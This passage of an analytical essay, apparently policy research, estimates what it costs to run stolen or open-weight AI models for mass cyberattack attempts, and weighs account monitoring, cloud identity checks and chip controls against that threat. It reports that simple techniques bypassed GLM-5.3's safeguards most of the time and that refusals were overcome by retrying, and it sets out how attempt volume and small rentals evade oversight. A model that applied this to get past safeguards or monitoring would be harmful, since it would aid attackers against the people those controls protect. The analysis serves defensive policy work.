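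The amount of hardware needed to run a stolen closed model is unknown, because the leading developers generally keep their models' sizes secret. A model with ten times as many weights as DeepSeek-V3 would need at least six H200 servers at 8 bits per weight. Those six would have less than 1% of their memory left for the text being processed, so a thief would realistically need seven or more, which would cost over $2 million.

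Running cost also depends on how many of its weights a model uses for each token, not only on the total. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion, and a closed model of the same size might use several times as many. Prices are a poor guide to this difference because they include an unknown profit margin.

### The cost of a million tokens

Once the model fits, the cost of running it is

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware / millions of tokens processed per hour

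Batching, which means working on many conversations at once, greatly affects the cost per token. A chip normally has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it produces, but batching lets it use one reading for many conversations. Each conversation then runs more slowly, but the chip produces more tokens in total, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that this total largely determines the cost per token. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot charges twice as much for a version of the model that runs two to three times faster, and the trade-off between speed and total output probably explains the higher price.

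Batching helps an attacker who makes thousands of independent attempts and doesn't mind if each one is slow, but it helps little with a single long run.

DeepSeek published figures for its own service in 2025. Over 24 hours, its V3 and R1 models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that cost $87,072, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. The servers each had eight H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market, so each server cost $16 an hour. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that a server could read about 73,700 tokens a second or write about 14,800, but not both at once. The cost per million tokens was therefore

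- $16 / 265.3 = $0.06 for reading
- $16 / 53.3 = $0.30 for writing

Multiplying these by the day's traffic gives about $87,000, which matches DeepSeek's total. At R1's list prices, the same traffic would have earned $562,027, more than six times the cost. A thief as efficient as DeepSeek could therefore pay much less per token than an ordinary customer.

Rental prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices for November 2026 of $1.60 per chip-hour for a group that includes the H100 and H200, and $5.45 for the newest chips. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists eight H100s from Amazon's cloud service at $47.757 an hour, or about $5.97 per chip. At DeepSeek's writing speed, a million tokens would cost $0.24 at the $1.60 median and $0.90 at Amazon's price.

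Newer chips and software have reduced the cost further. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives figures for a model with 1.6 trillion weights on Nvidia's GB300 system. They are based on an assumed cost of $2.31 per chip-hour for an owner who buys chips in huge quantities. The last column adjusts them to the median rental price of $5.45.

| Sessions at once | Tokens per second in each | Owner's cost per million tokens | Cost at the rental median |
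|---|---|---|---|
| About 415 | 103 | $0.008 | $0.019 |
| About 80 | 168 | $0.029 | $0.068 |
| About 2 | 234 | $0.11 | $0.26 |

These costs are low partly because the test replays the work of programming agents, whose requests are mostly text the system has already processed. The test still shows how much batching saves, since a token costs about 14 times as much with two sessions as with 415. At the median rental price, a run of 100 million tokens would cost between $1.90 and $26.

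An attacker gets the lowest price only by keeping the hardware busy. Renting a full GB300 rack of 72 chips at the median price would cost about $9,400 a day, however many attempts the attacker made.

### What open models offer for the money

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the abilities and running costs of open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

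AISI also gave the models ten runs each on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models even at its release.

Overall, AISI put the open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Those results also don't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI thinks its set-up slightly understated the open models' abilities, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

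Refusals hardly slowed the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but complied after a few more tries. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and rated the model's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's.

The cost of a 100-million-token run differed far more between models than their abilities did.

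| Model | Cost per run | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | 118 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 8,400 |

An attacker who wants only one success could do better with DeepSeek V4-Pro than with Opus 4.6, even if V4-Pro's success rate were only a seventieth as high. This doesn't hold if V4-Pro can't do the task at all.

AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices, so they show what a customer would pay for a hosted model rather than what it costs to run one. AISI used other companies to host the open models, and notes that real computing costs may differ. Still, in SemiAnalysis's test of a later version with 415 sessions, the owner's cost and the rental cost fall on either side of $1.19 for 100 million tokens, so the low price is plausible for an efficient operator.

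### How long does a stolen model stay ahead?

Open models limit what a theft is worth, because after a few months anyone can download a comparable model. Estimates of the delay depend on the test. Barry (October 2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. It scored 160, compared with 171 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

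*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found a shorter delay. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The measured delay also depends on the benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 of them and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Open models may look better on public benchmarks because developers can train for them.

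These estimates measure the delay from closed models that developers had already released, at least to selected organisations. Raschka remarks that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a thief who took an unreleased model might have a longer lead.

Open models are already useful to attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that each success by GLM-5.3 in a controlled browser-security test cost about $1,000 in computing.

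### Three attackers with the same task

Suppose an attacker needs one right answer and can check answers exactly, privately and for free. Each attempt writes 10,000 tokens after a short prompt, and 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Three attackers use equally capable models:

- An API customer uses Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's Scale tier. Each attempt carries a 0.2% chance that Anthropic closes the account at once.
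- A small group rents one eight-chip server at $1.60 per chip-hour. It reaches a tenth of DeepSeek's writing speed, because it has less expertise and can't spread the model over many machines.
- A state runs 10,000 chips at DeepSeek's full speed and the same hourly cost.

| | API customer | Small group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attempts per day | 115,000 | 12,800 | 160 million |
| Cost per day at that rate | $46,000 | $307 | $384,000 |
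| Cost per attempt | 40 cents | 2.4 cents | 0.24 cents |
| Most attempts in 30 days | 500,000 | 384,000 | 4.8 billion |
| Chance of success before detection, within 30 days | 5% | Near certain | Near certain |
| The same chance if 1 attempt in 10 million succeeds | 0.005% | 4% | Near certain |

The small group can make a ninth as many attempts per day as the API customer. It also makes fewer over a month, even though the customer reaches the $200,000 spending cap after about four days. But the group can keep trying until it succeeds, which takes less than a day on average. Anthropic closes the customer's account after about 480 attempts, or six minutes at full speed. If Anthropic took an hour to close it, the customer's chance of success would rise from 5% to 41%.

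Without any monitoring, the API customer would need about six hours and $12,000 to reach a 95% chance of success, while the group would need a little over two days and $720. The group's advantages are therefore secrecy and price, not the number of attempts.

On this task, the state gains almost nothing except speed from its much larger number of attempts. That number becomes decisive on a task where only 1 attempt in 10 million succeeds. The state would then expect about 16 successes a day, while the small group would need more than two years on average to get one.

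These results depend heavily on the assumptions about hardware. If the stolen model needs seven servers, the group with one server can't run it at full precision. Buying the server would cost at least $320,000 before the first attempt. Spread over three years, the purchase comes to about $290 to $380 a day before electricity, close to the rental price.

### Limits outside the model

The comparison assumed that the attacker could check each try privately and for free. If a target locks an account after ten failed tries, the attacker gets only ten tries on that account, however many servers they have. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the attacker will succeed about 1% of the time. Extra computing power can then help only by improving each try. If offline work raised the chance per try to 5%, ten tries would succeed about 40% of the time. Lockouts therefore protect best when attackers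 cannot test their ideas privately.

Targets that notice failed attempts can respond in other ways, such as fixing the weakness or disconnecting the intruder. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so open models' success rates on them are weak evidence of how much such responses would limit an attacker. Slow or expensive checks, such as laboratory tests, also still limit an attacker who has stolen a model.

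Expertise greatly affects how many attempts an attacker can make on the same hardware. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement in running DeepSeek V4 within 26 days. Without those improvements, one attempt would cost an attacker as much as a hundred attempts with them. Engineers at many companies improve the software for a popular open model, but an attacker with a stolen model may have to do this work alone, particularly if the model has an unusual architecture.

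Attackers also need chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 rental prices were high and almost no GPUs were available to rent. Sarı's median hourly price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

Older chips are cheaper to rent but can cost more per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares Nvidia's B300 with the older H100 at a very large owner's costs. A million tokens cost $0.10 on the B300 and $0.44 on the H100 at 45 tokens per second per user, and $0.16 and $1.16 at 71 tokens per second. Keeping the newest chips from an attacker could therefore raise the cost of each attempt four- to sevenfold. That would slow a large search but hardly matter to someone who needs only a few hundred short attempts.

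States differ greatly in how many chips they could use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Even China's share is far more than the 10,000 chips in the example. A government may still hesitate to use 10,000 chips this way, because running them for a year would cost about $140 million and keep them from other work.

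Hardware limits also weaken over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trail the best models by a year or less. If that continues, an attacker who can't afford to run today's best model may be able to get similar abilities from an ordinary computer a year later.

### Could someone else keep the meter?

Cloud companies could take over part of the developer's role by checking who rents their chips. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report some of those who train large models. Identity checks would give investigators a name and a payment record, and would make it harder for a customer whose account was closed to return under another name.

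Cloud providers that check their customers would have trouble recognising the small group in the example as a threat. The group rents eight chips for about $300 a day, as many ordinary businesses do, and runs a model instead of training one. A rule that covered only customers with thousands of chips wouldn't apply to it, and no check on cloud customers would affect a state that uses its own cluster. Providers could inspect what customers run, but this would undermine the privacy that hospitals, banks and other legitimate customers pay for.

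Checks would also have to cover most of the market, because Sarı tracks 75 providers and an attacker needs only one. If each provider independently had a 90% chance of rejecting the attacker, applying to ten would still give the attacker a 65% chance of getting a server. Sharing information about rejected customers would reduce that chance by making the providers' decisions less independent, but an honest customer wrongly rejected by one provider would then be more likely to be rejected by others.

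Controls built into chips could apply to owners as well as renters. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, called for exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. This could help reveal smuggling, but it would not restrict a thief who uses chips in a permitted country. A more ambitious proposal is a licence that expires, so that a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new authorisation code. The authority issuing the codes could then cut off an owner it found misusing a model.

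The authority would still need to find the misuse. The calculations that produce a harmful answer look much like those that produce a harmless one, so measuring how much work a chip does is far easier than determining what the work is for. A control on new chips would also not cover the millions already in use, and an owner with a skilled team and physical possession of the chips might eventually disable it. Foreign buyers might switch to chips without such controls, and Shan and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek V4 already include Huawei chips. Buyers would also have reason to worry that a foreign government, or a hacker who stole the authority's keys, could shut down hospitals and businesses.

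A simple cap on use would have to be extremely low to replace the developer's quota. A cap that cut the state's cluster to 1% of its capacity would still allow 1.6 million attempts a day. On the task where 1 attempt in 10 million succeeds, the state would have a 15% chance of success in a day and a 99% chance within a month. Few honest buyers would pay for chips they could use only 1% of the time.
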